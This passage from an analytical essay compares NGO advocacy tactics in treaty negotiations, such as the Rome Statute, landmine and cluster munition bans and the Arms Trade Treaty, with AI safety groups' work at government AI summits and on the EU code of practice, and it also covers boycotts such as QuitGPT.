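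The compromise came from governments. Argentina suggested requiring a panel of judges to approve each investigation, and in 1998 it formally proposed this with Germany. The NGO Coalition for an International Criminal Court welcomed the proposal in its *Report on the March-April 1998 Session of the Preparatory Committee* (1998). Opponents who had warned of a reckless prosecutor now had to argue that the judges would be reckless too.

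A week into the Rome conference, the United States changed its argument and circulated a paper warning that complaints would overwhelm an independent prosecutor. The Lawyers Committee for Human Rights, a New York group, answered the paper point by point within two days. Richard Goldstone, the first prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, came to Rome and told delegates that, in his experience, the risk was small. The final statute includes the independent prosecutor and the panel of judges.

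Some NGOs and a few states had wanted victims themselves to be able to start cases. Most coalition members knew governments would refuse, but this bolder demand helped by making an independent prosecutor look moderate.

Philippe Kirsch, the Canadian diplomat who chaired the negotiations, later listed the independent prosecutor among features that might not have appeared without NGO pressure. Deitelhoff (2009), in *The Discursive Process of Legalization*, attributes the court's creation to persuasion during the negotiations, which changed how states saw their interests. The political scientist Michael Struett also stresses the force of NGO arguments in his 2008 book on the court's creation. But Pace himself points out that the 1997 elections brought friendlier governments to Britain and France, which had both previously opposed an independent prosecutor. NGOs did not cause those elections,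 but they had a detailed proposal ready when the new ministers arrived. Preparing in this way may be most of what good insiders can do.

### The Women's Caucus

A few activists at the February 1997 preparatory session noticed that almost nobody was working on crimes against women. They founded the Women's Caucus for Gender Justice, which had more than 300 member organisations by the time of the Rome conference and kept at least a dozen people there throughout. Some were lawyers who could cite precedents, and others came from war zones and could describe what had happened to them or their neighbours.

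Rape would probably have been in the statute without the caucus. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda could already try it as a crime against humanity, as Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Reproductive Violence in International Law* (2024) notes, and New Zealand and Switzerland had proposed adding it to the war crimes before the caucus was properly organised. The caucus went further in its *Recommendations and Commentary For December 1997 PrepCom* (1997), which proposed a separate paragraph listing rape, sexual slavery, forced prostitution, forced pregnancy and forced sterilisation. The paragraph that states put into the draft statute at that session follows this wording almost exactly, which is strong evidence that the caucus influenced it.

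The caucus also wanted the statute to protect people from persecution on grounds of "gender" instead of "sex". CUNY School of Law's *How the HRGJ Clinic won Gender Persecution in the Rome Statute* reports that only a handful of delegates supported this at first. Conservative religious groups, mostly Canadian and American, lobbied against it alongside the Vatican. They feared that "gender" would introduce gay rights and that a crime of forced pregnancy would make abortion bans illegal. An Australian diplomat settled both disputes by negotiating definitions. The statute defined "gender" as the two sexes "within the context of society", and its definition of forced pregnancy included a sentence that left national pregnancy laws unaffected.

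Pace told Stanley Center interviewers that the provisions on sexual violence would not have happened without the caucus. This seems right about the drafting, but Bosnia did at least as much to keep the clause on forced pregnancy, by documenting the crime and lobbying other Muslim countries.

### What the coalition lost

NGOs also wanted universal jurisdiction, meaning that the court could try anyone for these crimes without any state's consent. Suppose a colonel from country A orders a massacre in country B, some of the victims are citizens of country C, and police arrest the colonel in country D. Germany proposed that the court need no state's consent. South Korea proposed that consent from any one of the four countries be enough, given either by joining the treaty or by agreeing to the specific case. The United States wanted only A's consent to count.

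By the coalition's count, 85 per cent of the states that took a position supported the South Korean plan by 13 July. Two days later the five permanent members of the Security Council met privately to prepare their own package. Most delegations did not know its contents, and the few like-minded governments that saw it kept them secret, so NGOs could not criticise it publicly. Kirsch's final text required consent from either the state where the crime occurred or the accused's state of nationality. A leader who commits atrocities in his own country can avoid the court unless that country has accepted its jurisdiction or the Security Council refers the case.

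The NGOs had made mistakes. Amnesty and the Lawyers Committee spelled out their support for universal jurisdiction only in May 1998, a month before the conference. Many papers called for "inherent" jurisdiction, which some delegates took to mean universal jurisdiction and others something much weaker. And when the German plan disappeared from the list of options on 6 July, there was too little protest to bring it back. That left South Korea's compromise as the most radical proposal remaining. The NGOs no longer had a more extreme option to protect the one they wanted, as they'd had in the negotiations over the prosecutor.

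A small group of anti-nuclear organisations fared worse. They wanted the statute to make using nuclear weapons a war crime, and argued that banning chemical and biological weapons alone would criminalise "the poor man's weapons of mass destruction". Arab governments made the same argument for a different purpose, and in the last week negotiators removed the explicit references to chemical and biological weapons. Hardly anyone in Rome was defending those references. The big human rights groups had avoided the subject, and the landmine campaigners, who had won their own treaty months earlier, did not attend.

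### Why consensus worked for blinding lasers

The Rome conference ended in a vote, but the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers shows what insiders can achieve when every state has a veto. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue in the 1980s. Between 1989 and 1991, the International Committee of the Red Cross brought together eye doctors, military officers and lawyers to work out what such a weapon would do, and concluded that it would blind soldiers permanently with little chance of treatment. In 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of American laser programmes. That September, the Pentagon announced a policy against lasers designed to blind, shortly before a CCW review conference in Vienna adopted the protocol.

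The negotiators made the protocol on blinding lasers easy for armies to accept. It covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies kept the rangefinders and target designators they relied on, along with lasers that disable optical equipment, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident. It bans using and transferring the weapons but not making them. Rich armies also had reason to fear a cheap device that could blind their pilots.

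States also discussed landmines at the same conference, under the same rule and with many of the same NGOs present. Those talks broke down and resumed the following year, when states agreed on restrictions far short of a ban. The insiders were as skilled on mines as on lasers, but a mine ban was harder to win because armies used mines.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

Control Arms and its allies spent years inside the UN talks on arms transfers. In 2009, the United States agreed to take part on condition that the negotiators decided by consensus. In July 2012, it ended the first conference by asking for more time. At the second, in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote five days later.

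The delay between the two conferences helped the campaigners. The July 2012 draft asked exporters only to consider "feasible measures" to stop their weapons being used for gender-based violence. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, Amnesty and others campaigned under the slogan "Make It Binding". Article 7(4) of the final treaty obliges an exporting state to take the risk of such violence into account when it decides whether to allow a sale. The 2012 draft also had a large loophole, because it prohibited transfers made "for the purpose of" helping someone commit genocide or war crimes, and hardly any exporter has that purpose. The final text prohibits a transfer if the exporting government knows that the weapons would be used in such crimes.

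Other provisions of the treaty are weaker. A state must refuse an export only if it finds an "overriding" risk of serious harm, and the treaty does not define "overriding". New Zealand has declared that it will interpret the word as "substantial", but other governments can interpret it in ways that allow more exports. The treaty covers exports of ammunition and parts but exempts them from most of the duties that apply to complete weapons. States can also omit commercially sensitive information from their reports. The United Kingdom, which had sponsored the treaty, kept selling arms to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen.

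Gun owners' groups used the same access. Wayne LaPierre, who ran the National Rifle Association (NRA), told the 2012 conference that the treaty must not cover civilian firearms. The World Forum on Shooting Activities, an international federation of such groups, also lobbied delegates. They did not get the exemption, but the treaty's preamble acknowledges lawful ownership of weapons for recreation and sport. The NRA did better in Washington. During the 2013 conference, the Senate voted 53 to 46 for a budget amendment against joining the treaty. President Obama signed the treaty anyway, but the Senate never approved it. In 2019, President Trump announced at the NRA's annual meeting that he was withdrawing the signature.

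### What insiders risk

Insiders can lose their access when it matters most. In the last week at Rome, the permanent members negotiated in a room the coalition could not enter. In a process with one host government, an election alone may end a group's access.

Dilution is harder to resist than exclusion because it happens in small steps, and accepting each one can look better than losing the clause. Before the Rome conference, the main human rights organisations had opposed any power for the Security Council to block prosecutions. Singapore proposed that the Council could suspend a case for twelve months at a time, but only by a positive vote, so that a single permanent member could no longer stop a prosecution alone. By the final week, the NGOs' joint appeal no longer mentioned the subject. This trade was sensible, but a coalition that makes many such trades could end up with a text that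 is not worth having.

Insiders can also be co-opted, meaning they start to defend the process because they belong to it. Staff build careers around a forum, donors pay for attendance, and diplomats become friends, so insiders have reasons to call the latest meeting useful even if the talks produce nothing year after year. The Rome NGOs seem to have avoided this. Amnesty and Human Rights Watch condemned the jurisdiction clause as soon as they saw the final text. According to Pace, some members still thought at two in the morning on the last day that it might be better to postpone the treaty. It helped that the conference had an end date, so nobody could spend years preparing for the next session.

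### AI safety groups at the summits

Governments have held a series of summits on AI since November 2023, when the United Kingdom invited 28 countries, the European Union, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park. The guests included the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alignment Research Center, which work on severe risks from advanced AI, a field that few ministers had heard of a year earlier. More than 100 other organisations, including trade unions and digital rights groups, signed an open letter complaining that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

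One provision from these meetings can be traced with some confidence to an NGO. In September 2023 the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, now the independent organisation METR, proposed "responsible scaling policies". A developer would state in advance what level of dangerous abilities its safeguards could handle, test its models for those abilities, and stop if a model exceeded that level. The British government included a version of this in its guidance on company safety policies, published days before the Bletchley summit. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risk they could not keep below them.

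The documentary record is as good as the one for the Women's Caucus paragraph, but governments received the idea from a company as well as from an NGO. Anthropic, advised by METR, had published the first such policy a week before METR described the idea. Companies also had a reason to like it, because each sets its own thresholds. The Seoul promises have no enforcement mechanism. Twenty companies eventually made them, but in 2025 METR could find published policies from only twelve.

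After the Seoul summit, the hosts paid less attention to severe risks. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and concentrated on investment and public benefit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the declaration. India organised its AI Impact Summit of February 2026 around "people, planet and progress", and only one of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI. Safety groups still attended, but they had less to negotiate. The summits have no mandate to set up a treaty conference, and each new host can rewrite the agenda.

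### The European code of practice

AI safety specialists got closer to the drafting in Brussels. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that make general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out how they can show they comply. Nearly a thousand people and organisations signed up to take part when work on the code began in September 2024. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead four working groups and write the text. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who has warned for years about losing control of AI, chaired the group on technical risk mitigation. The vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank on AI risk.

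People from AI safety organisations drafted the text themselves, although the Commission chose them as individuals, whereas NGOs at Rome had to find a delegation willing to propose their wording. The final code, published in July 2025, requires companies with the most capable models to write a safety framework, define levels of risk and decide beforehand which levels are unacceptable. Companies had already promised this at Seoul, but the promise is now tied to a law that provides for fines. The code also names loss of control as one of four risks that these companies must always assess, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

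The companies had better access than most NGOs. The Commission invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants sent written comments and attended large online meetings. Regulators normally consult the firms that will have to follow a rule, but these firms could also refuse to sign, which gave them leverage that no NGO had. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

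The requirement for outside testing survived, but with a loophole. Companies must have independent experts evaluate their riskiest models unless they search early and fail to find anyone qualified. Digital rights groups lost more, because the third draft moved discrimination from the risks that companies must assess to those they might consider, and protests did not reverse the change. The code therefore reflects the worries of AI safety groups better than those of organisations with far more members, probably largely because of who drafted it.

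### Money and staff

Steve Goose told Docherty and colleagues' conference that governments relied on NGOs in the landmine campaign because "we knew more than they did". AI safety groups rarely know more than the companies. They need access to unreleased models, and many of their staff gained their expertise at the companies they now monitor. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center and then moved to the American government's AI safety institute. Jade Leung went from the Centre for the Governance of AI to OpenAI and then to the British institute.

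Some of the field's funders and founders have also invested in Anthropic. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Critics conclude that groups with these ties will prefer rules that the leading companies can accept, and will talk more about future catastrophes than about harm from products already on sale.

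Defenders of these ties reply that nobody else could do the work. Testers who have never had inside access to a frontier model will miss things, and former employees can recognise misleading safety claims. Investors may also want strict rules because of what they have seen. Some groups with these connections have fought the industry openly. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored a California safety bill in 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed.

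The Rome coalition also took money from people it was trying to influence. The European Union and several like-minded governments helped pay for its secretariat, whose budget passed a million dollars in 1998. Pace insists that the grants came with no strings attached. But those governments shared the coalition's goal of a strong court, so a closer parallel to AI would be if Control Arms had shareholders in weapons manufacturers among its donors and former weapons engineers on its staff. Such a group might still do honest and useful work, but it would have to disclose a great deal before anybody relied on it.

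METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. When it published its findings on GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the report.

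## Boycotts, walkouts and rejecting a weak text

A coalition that fears being co-opted, or that seems likely to lose a clause it wants, can threaten to stop cooperating. People use the word "boycott" for at least four ways of doing this. Campaigners can leave a negotiation. They can stay and urge states to reject a text they consider too weak. They can refuse to buy from a company or work with an institution. Or they can sell a company's shares and press banks and pension funds to do the same.

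People confuse boycotts, walkouts and the rejection of a weak text even while they are happening. In November 2011, Poland's delegate to a conference in Geneva complained of an "insistent call to boycott" talks on cluster munitions, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011). But the governments he was criticising won by staying until the last evening.

### When leaving gives leverage

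In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between two options for a dissatisfied customer, member or citizen, who can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns this choice into a game between a citizen and a government. The game also fits a coalition and the host of a negotiation.

Suppose the host gains 1 by dropping a clause that the coalition wants. Keeping the coalition present is worth L to the host, perhaps because it makes the talks look legitimate. For the coalition, leaving is worth E, staying and accepting the loss is worth 0, and protesting lowers its payoff by c. If the host restores the clause, it gives up the 1 but keeps L. If it ignores the protest and the coalition walks out, it keeps the 1 but loses L. The host therefore restores the clause only if L is greater than 1 and E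 is greater than 0. If E is also greater than 1 − c, the coalition leaves without protesting.

A boycott or walkout can work only if the process can't succeed without the coalition and the coalition has a better alternative. Most NGOs don't meet the first condition at a treaty conference, because states can adopt a text without them.

The model assumes that the group has already organised. Hirschman thought that people sometimes complain harder because they cannot leave, so voice can work without a threat to leave. The decision rule also matters, because under consensus a state can block a text only if it is present to object. A government that wants to stop a text should therefore stay in the talks.

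### The cluster munition protocol of 2011

The United States and others refused to negotiate on cluster munitions in the CCW from 2000 to 2007, according to *Cluster munitions and the CCW* by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons. Norway then started separate talks, which produced the 2008 ban. Once those talks were under way, the United States asked for negotiations in the CCW after all. By November 2011 the CCW had a draft protocol that would have applied alongside the ban.

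The United Nations' *Draft Protocol on Cluster Munitions* (2011) prohibited weapons made before 1980. States could keep newer ones indefinitely if the weapons had either a failure rate below 1 per cent or one safeguard, such as a self-destruct mechanism. A state could delay giving up the rest for eight years and then for four more. During that time it could still use them to defend its territory or honour existing security agreements, if a senior commander or political authority approved.

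Supporters of the protocol had a serious case. According to Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails*, the head of the American delegation said the 1980 rule alone would cover more than two million weapons in the US stockpile. Ukraine expected to lose the use of over 60 per cent of its 700,000 tons of cluster munitions. France, which had joined the ban, estimated that the protocol would affect four to five times as many weapons as the ban alone.

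Opponents replied that most of the pre-1980 weapons were near the end of their shelf life, so armies would soon have to destroy them anyway. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on the Draft CCW Protocol on Cluster Munitions* (2011) estimated that states outside the ban could go on using about two-thirds of their stocks. The draft did not change the duties of the ban's members, so opponents' worry was that it would weaken stigma, the disapproval that discourages even states outside a treaty from using the weapon it bans. Austria's Alexander Kmentt said the ban's members were being asked to give a "seal of approval for continued use". France's delegate answered that a limit on emissions does not legitimise pollution up to the limit.

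Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2011) urged states to show that there was no consensus. The Cluster Munition Coalition then compared each new draft with the previous one and left copies of its analysis at the back of the room. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munition Coalition Analysis of CCW Draft Protocol VI on Cluster Munitions* (2011) acknowledges several small improvements but also notes that a duty to "prevent and alleviate" suffering had become a duty only to alleviate it. Small delegations could easily have missed this change.

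On the last afternoon, the United States proposed deleting most of the draft's references to using the weapons, so that nobody could read it as authorising their use. Costa Rica asked for a break to discuss this. When the meeting resumed fifty minutes later, Costa Rica said on behalf of 50 states that there was no consensus. The president asked whether anyone opposed the amended text. The Honduran delegate said he was surprised by the question, since he and 49 others had just answered it. Nigeria's representative remarked that, in a less enlightened setting, the question could sound like a dare to stand up against the United States. The president then dropped the protocol.

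One objection would have been enough to block the text, but 50 made it harder to isolate and blame a single government. Not all 50 had a veto. Israel complained that some did not belong to the CCW, and Nigeria itself spoke as an observer. Arms Control Today's count of "more than 50" CCW parties in opposition is therefore probably too high.

The 2008 ban made the refusal credible. According to the Arms Control Association's *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus on Weak Cluster Munitions Protocol*, 76 CCW members had already joined this stronger treaty. These governments would keep the treaty they preferred if the talks failed, and the United States could not get a protocol without their consent. This met both of the model's conditions without anyone having to walk out.

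The coalition's contribution is harder to judge. It asked states to deny consensus, which closely matches what they did, but 29 of them were already denying it when the conference opened, according to Article 36's *Strong resistance to US-led effort to permit cluster bomb use*. Austria, Mexico and Norway had circulated a rival draft in July. Members of the ban were also divided. Australia and Germany were willing to work with the text, and Oireachtas (2012), a record from the Irish parliament, shows that Ireland had been ready to negotiate one compatible with the ban. The coalition probably contributed most by keeping the objectors informed and united.

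Later events weaken Human Rights Watch's argument that the protocol might not require states to do anything they were not already planning. American policy at the time was to stop using cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 per cent after 2018. The Pentagon abandoned that deadline in 2017, and in 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells with a stated failure rate of up to 2.35 per cent. The draft protocol's limits on transfers had no grace period, so they would probably have prohibited those shipments if the United States had joined, though nobody can know whether it would have. France's delegate called relying on the ban alone a gamble, which seems fair.

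### The states that boycotted the nuclear ban talks

The nuclear-armed states made the opposite choice in 2017, when all nine stayed away from the negotiations on a nuclear ban in New York. Every NATO member except the Netherlands also stayed away. As the talks opened, the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, stood outside the hall with allied diplomats and said that about 40 countries would not take part. Japan did not participate either, after its ambassador gave a speech explaining why. The talks continued because the conference could decide by vote.

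Their absence made the prohibitions easier to write. Few of the delegations present wanted an exception for nuclear deterrence, and the treaty bans even threatening to use nuclear weapons or hosting another country's. The Netherlands argued that the text conflicted with its NATO commitments and cast the only vote against it. If thirty more delegations had made the same argument, the supporters might still have won the vote, but finishing in four weeks of negotiation would have been much harder.

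The treaty's provisions on verification are thin. They leave the job of checking that a state has dismantled its weapons to an authority to be chosen later. They also left the deadline for destroying the weapons to the first meeting of the parties, which set it at ten years in 2022. South Africa, which had given up a small arsenal around 1990, was the only participant that had ever dismantled its own nuclear weapons. The absence of nuclear-armed states and the short timetable probably explain some of the vagueness. Many delegates also thought it made little sense to settle the details before a nuclear-armed state wanted to join.

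The boycotting governments could leave cheaply because they kept their weapons either way. They also gave up their chance to weaken the text.

### General Electric

Infact, a Boston group now called Corporate Accountability, launched a boycott of General Electric (GE) in June 1986 because the company made parts for nuclear weapons. Infact paid particular attention to hospitals. Kathryn Mulvey of Infact told Multinational Monitor (2001) that the contradiction between life-saving medical equipment and nuclear weapons was especially plain. Religious hospitals became the boycott's largest supporters. In November 1992 GE announced that it was selling its aerospace division to Martin Marietta, and Infact declared victory when the sale closed in April 1993.

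Infact estimated that GE lost $50.5 million in medical sales, according to *GE boycott ends, victory declared*, a trade report from the time in Diagnostic Imaging. Infact told Multinational Monitor that the loss was at least $75 million, and Corporate Accountability's *Boycott stops GE's nuclear weapons business* (1993) gives more than $100 million. GE's medical division had revenue of about $3.5 billion a year. At that rate, $50.5 million is roughly 0.2 per cent of the division's sales over the seven years.

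A simpler explanation for the sale is that the Cold War had ended and defence budgets were falling. *Aerospace Unit Sale Illustrates GE's Modus Operandi* (Kramer, 1992) reports that GE's chairman, Jack Welch, wanted to keep only businesses that were first or second in their markets, and that a company spokesman linked the sale to the defence industry's prospects. GE also took $1 billion of preferred stock and two board seats in Martin Marietta, the company that bought the division.

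The boycott may have made GE more willing to sell. *The Military Industrial Complex and Corporate Accountability* (Hartung, 2024), written with the campaign's own staff, claims only that the boycott "helped secure" GE's exit, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. The weapons work moved to a new owner.

### Divestment

Selling shares has the same weakness, since somebody else buys them. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2020), in *Exit vs. Voice*, modelled investors who care about the harm a company does. If most shareholders are socially responsible, they can get the best outcome by staying and voting for it, but not by selling. If most are purely selfish, exit works better than voice, but neither usually solves the whole problem. Divestment therefore makes most sense when the concerned shareholders are a minority who cannot win a vote.

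The campaign against cluster munitions had an advantage here because several governments that joined the ban, including Belgium and Ireland, also prohibited investment in the manufacturers. In 2016 Textron, the last American producer of cluster munitions, announced that it would stop making them. It cited falling orders and difficulty getting political approval for exports. A few months earlier, the Obama administration had held up deliveries to Saudi Arabia because of civilian casualties in Yemen. Lost investors may have added to the pressure, but the reasons Textron gave concerned sales.

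Many banks and pension funds also exclude nuclear weapons makers. After states adopted the nuclear ban, the large Dutch pension fund ABP announced in 2018 that it would do so. No major contractor has publicly cited divestment as its reason for leaving nuclear weapons work. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) still presents the GE boycott as a precedent in *Compelling a Corporation to End Its Involvement in Nuclear Weapons Production*.

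### KAIST

In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) opened a research centre with Hanwha Systems, a South Korean arms company. In April about 50 AI researchers from around the world said they would stop collaborating with any part of the university until it promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. KAIST's president made that promise almost immediately, and the researchers called off the boycott within days.

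KAIST replied quickly, and the sequence makes it hard to doubt that the letter prompted the reply. The researchers had leverage because they could easily work with other universities, while KAIST wanted foreign visitors and co-authors. But the promise required little of KAIST, which said it had never intended to build such weapons. The centre stayed open, and no public evidence shows that KAIST dropped a project.

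*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) attributes successes like this partly to the scarcity of AI researchers, which gave them bargaining power over employers. That power would shrink if AI systems did more of the research, just when many safety campaigners would most want to use it.

### Leaving AI institutions

The clearest walkout in AI advocacy came in October 2020, when the digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI. Technology companies had founded the partnership in 2016 to work on good practice with non-profits, and by 2020 it had more than 90 members. Access Now said it had not found that the partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes or made them consult civil society more systematically. Access Now lost very little by leaving, but the partnership did not need it and continued with its other non-profits. There is no documented change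 in company behaviour as a result of the resignation.

Civil society groups have mostly criticised the AI summits without boycotting them. Many of the organisations that signed the open letter about Bletchley had no place at the summit, so they could not boycott it. French critics held a counter-summit during the Paris summit in February 2025. Neither protest led to a documented change in a summit text. Governments sign the declarations, so NGOs cannot stop one by withholding their endorsement.

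### Consumer boycotts in 2026

QuitGPT, the largest consumer boycott of an AI company so far, began as a protest against OpenAI's government contracts and its leaders' political donations, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. It grew after 28 February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Euronews' *Cancel ChatGPT* (2026) reports that talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic had broken down hours earlier.

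QuitGPT's website displayed a figure of 1.2 million. But a reader commenting on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting ChatGPT*, a forum post about the campaign, noted that this seemed to include anyone who ticked any of several boxes, only one of which was for cancelling a subscription. The same reader asked whether leaving the free version might save OpenAI money, since free users use computing power. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, most of those who left were free users, though many paying customers also cancelled.

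OpenAI defended its Pentagon deal by pointing to "technical safeguards" in the contract, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). There is no documented case of OpenAI giving up military work because of the boycott. The boycott had a better-documented effect on a competitor, Anthropic, whose app downloads quadrupled in ten days.

That may be a success for people who object to OpenAI's politics or its Pentagon contract. It does much less for people worried about frontier AI risk, because the customers moved to another company building frontier AI. By contrast, a hospital that boycotted GE could buy its scanner from a firm with no part in making nuclear weapons.

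Some AI safety advocates would rather copy the campaigns that persuaded food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Those campaigners put steady pressure on one company at a time and made a specific demand. A company tends to give in when resisting the campaign would cost at least as much as meeting the demand. Buying different eggs has a modest, predictable cost, but a developer that pauses may fear losing its whole market to a competitor, so a campaign would have to threaten enormous losses to succeed. Pressure looks more promising for cheaper demands, such as an outside audit, though campaigners would first have to specify what the auditors should check. A company with many other products, such as Microsoft, may also be more exposed to pressure than one that sells little besides AI, much as anger about GE's weapons work put its scanner sales at risk.

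Rejecting a weak AI treaty would be riskier than rejecting the cluster munition protocol, because no stronger treaty on frontier AI exists. The European Union's members come closest to having a fallback, since they could reject a global text weaker than the AI Act and still enforce their own rules on companies that sell in Europe. Elsewhere, campaigners who defeated a weak text might be left with no binding rules.

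## Moving the negotiation to a forum without a veto

The governments that rejected the cluster munition protocol in 2011 already had a stronger treaty because Norway had moved the negotiations out of the CCW four years earlier. Canada had done the same for landmines in 1996. A parallel process takes away an unwilling state's power to stop others from writing a treaty, though it cannot make that state join.

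### How a parallel process works

First, an official forum fails in public, which makes leaving it look reasonable. One government then invites others to a conference on a single weapon and sets a date for signing a treaty, usually a year or two away. The host and its allies circulate a draft early and ask governments to sign a short declaration of the treaty's aims. Only governments that sign the declaration can vote at the final conference. If they cannot agree on a clause there, two-thirds of the voters can adopt it.

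These rules weaken tactics that work well under consensus. A government that dislikes a treaty can normally join the talks, praise their purpose and keep asking for more study. The declaration forces it to endorse the aim before it gets a vote on the details, and the deadline makes delay harder. The voting rule matters even if nobody calls a vote, because a delegation that expects to lose has good reason to accept a small concession first. Neither the landmine conference nor the cluster munition conference needed a vote.

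### The Ottawa Process

On 3 May 1996, the CCW's members finished revising their rules on landmines. The new protocol required armies to make anti-personnel mines detectable, and to use self-destructing ones unless they fenced and guarded the minefield. Governments could delay the most expensive requirements for nine years. By then, more than 40 states wanted a total ban, according to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* by Maslen and Herby (1998), who both worked for the ICRC and took part in the later negotiations.

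At the end of the conference, Canada's delegation announced a meeting of pro-ban states. It took place in Ottawa that October, with 50 governments as full participants and 24 as observers. They adopted a declaration committing participants to work for a ban treaty at the earliest possible date (Maresca, 2009). Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, closed the meeting by inviting every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign such a treaty. The invitation surprised the governments present. Only about 50 publicly supported a ban, and many people thought the CCW protocol was the strictest agreement available.

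Austria circulated a draft treaty within weeks. In December the UN General Assembly voted 157 to none, with 10 abstentions, to urge states to negotiate a ban as soon as possible. Attendance grew with each meeting that followed. Officials from 111 governments discussed the draft in Vienna in February 1997, and 121 countries sent people to a session on verification that Germany hosted in Bonn in late April. In June, 156 states came to Brussels, where 97 signed a declaration calling for a comprehensive ban, the destruction of stockpiles and help with mine clearance. Norway then allowed only states that supported the declaration to vote at the final conference in Oslo. Everyone else, including the ICRC and the landmine campaign, could attend as observers.

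The United States had wanted to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, a permanent UN forum in Geneva. Kamnerdrat (2026) notes in *From Landmines to Algorithms* that France and the United Kingdom also preferred this forum, where every member has a veto. The conference never opened negotiations on mines, and in August 1997 the United States decided to join the talks in Oslo after all.

The American delegation arrived with a list of exceptions. It wanted to keep mines in Korea, through a clause covering any UN command where an armistice was in force. It wanted to keep the anti-personnel mines that its forces packed with anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from removing the anti-tank mines by hand. It also wanted to exempt mines that one country stored on another's territory, which would have protected American stocks in allied states.

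Other delegations discussed the Korean clause at length before refusing it. Korea was a special case, but any government with a hostile neighbour could have asked for the same treatment. The exception for mixed systems would have made the same mine legal or illegal depending on what an army packed beside it. Delegates were more open to a transition period for every state, and dropped the idea only when the United States indicated that this would not be enough for it to sign early. The landmine campaign lobbied against any exceptions throughout.

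On 17 September the United States withdrew its proposals, and President Clinton announced that the country would not sign. The conference adopted the treaty the next day. Maslen and Herby give much of the credit to the chairman, Jakob Selebi of South Africa, and also mention the press attention after Princess Diana died the day before the conference opened. In December, fourteen months after Axworthy's speech, 121 governments signed in Ottawa by Maslen and Herby's count, or 122 according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*.

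### What the voting rule protected

The new forum's effect is easiest to see in the definition of an anti-personnel mine. Austria's first draft copied the CCW's wording. In Vienna, the ICRC and the landmine campaign called for deleting the word "primarily". Opinion there was about evenly divided, but Austria removed it from its next draft a month later.

| | First Austrian draft, late 1996 | Second Austrian draft, March 1997 |
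|---|---|---|
| Core of the definition | A mine "primarily designed to be exploded by" a person | A mine "designed to be exploded by" a person |
| Anti-vehicle mines fitted with a device that explodes if someone tampers with them | Not mentioned | Expressly excluded |
| A mine that a footstep sets off, but whose owner claims it has some other main purpose | Arguably allowed | Banned |

The ICRC worried about the case in the last row. Germany and more than 20 other delegations had already declared in 1996 that "primarily" was there only to exclude anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices. Austria wrote this narrow reading into the treaty text. Sweden and the United Kingdom pointed out in Brussels that the new definition would differ from the CCW's, but neither could insist on keeping "primarily", as a single government could have in the CCW.

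The total ban would almost certainly have failed under a consensus rule. The ICRC calls the treaty the first under the laws of war to completely ban a weapon already in widespread use. At Oslo, one state proposed a "temporary arrangement" that would have let governments use mines in exceptional circumstances for their national security. The others rejected it because they thought any exception of this kind would undermine the treaty.

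The ban on reservations was also at risk. A reservation lets a state join a treaty while exempting itself from part of it. Austria's first draft included the ban, and several states at Oslo tried to delete it or suspend it during armed conflict. If they had succeeded, the United States might have joined with an exception for Korea. Some governments later got around the ban to a small extent through their declarations on joint operations.

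Victim assistance is a more doubtful example. The Brussels Declaration did not mention it. In its comments on the third draft, the ICRC asked for a clause on care and rehabilitation, and at Oslo the campaign proposed adding the social and economic reintegration of survivors. Both are in the final text, which is good evidence of NGO influence. But a state has to help only if it is "in a position to do so". In 2003 the CCW's members adopted almost the same clause by consensus in a protocol on unexploded ordnance, so the veto didn't rule out this weaker duty.

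Campaigners also lost arguments in Oslo. They and Colombia wanted the treaty to cover rebel groups expressly, but it doesn't. Switzerland could not persuade the conference to require states to prosecute their own nationals for using mines. Austria first proposed clearing all minefields within five years, but states with severe contamination could not have done this. The final text allows ten years, with possible extensions, largely as the ICRC suggested. Norway, Sweden and Switzerland argued that detailed verification might put states off joining, and the treaty relies instead on annual reports and fact-finding missions.

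### The Oslo Process

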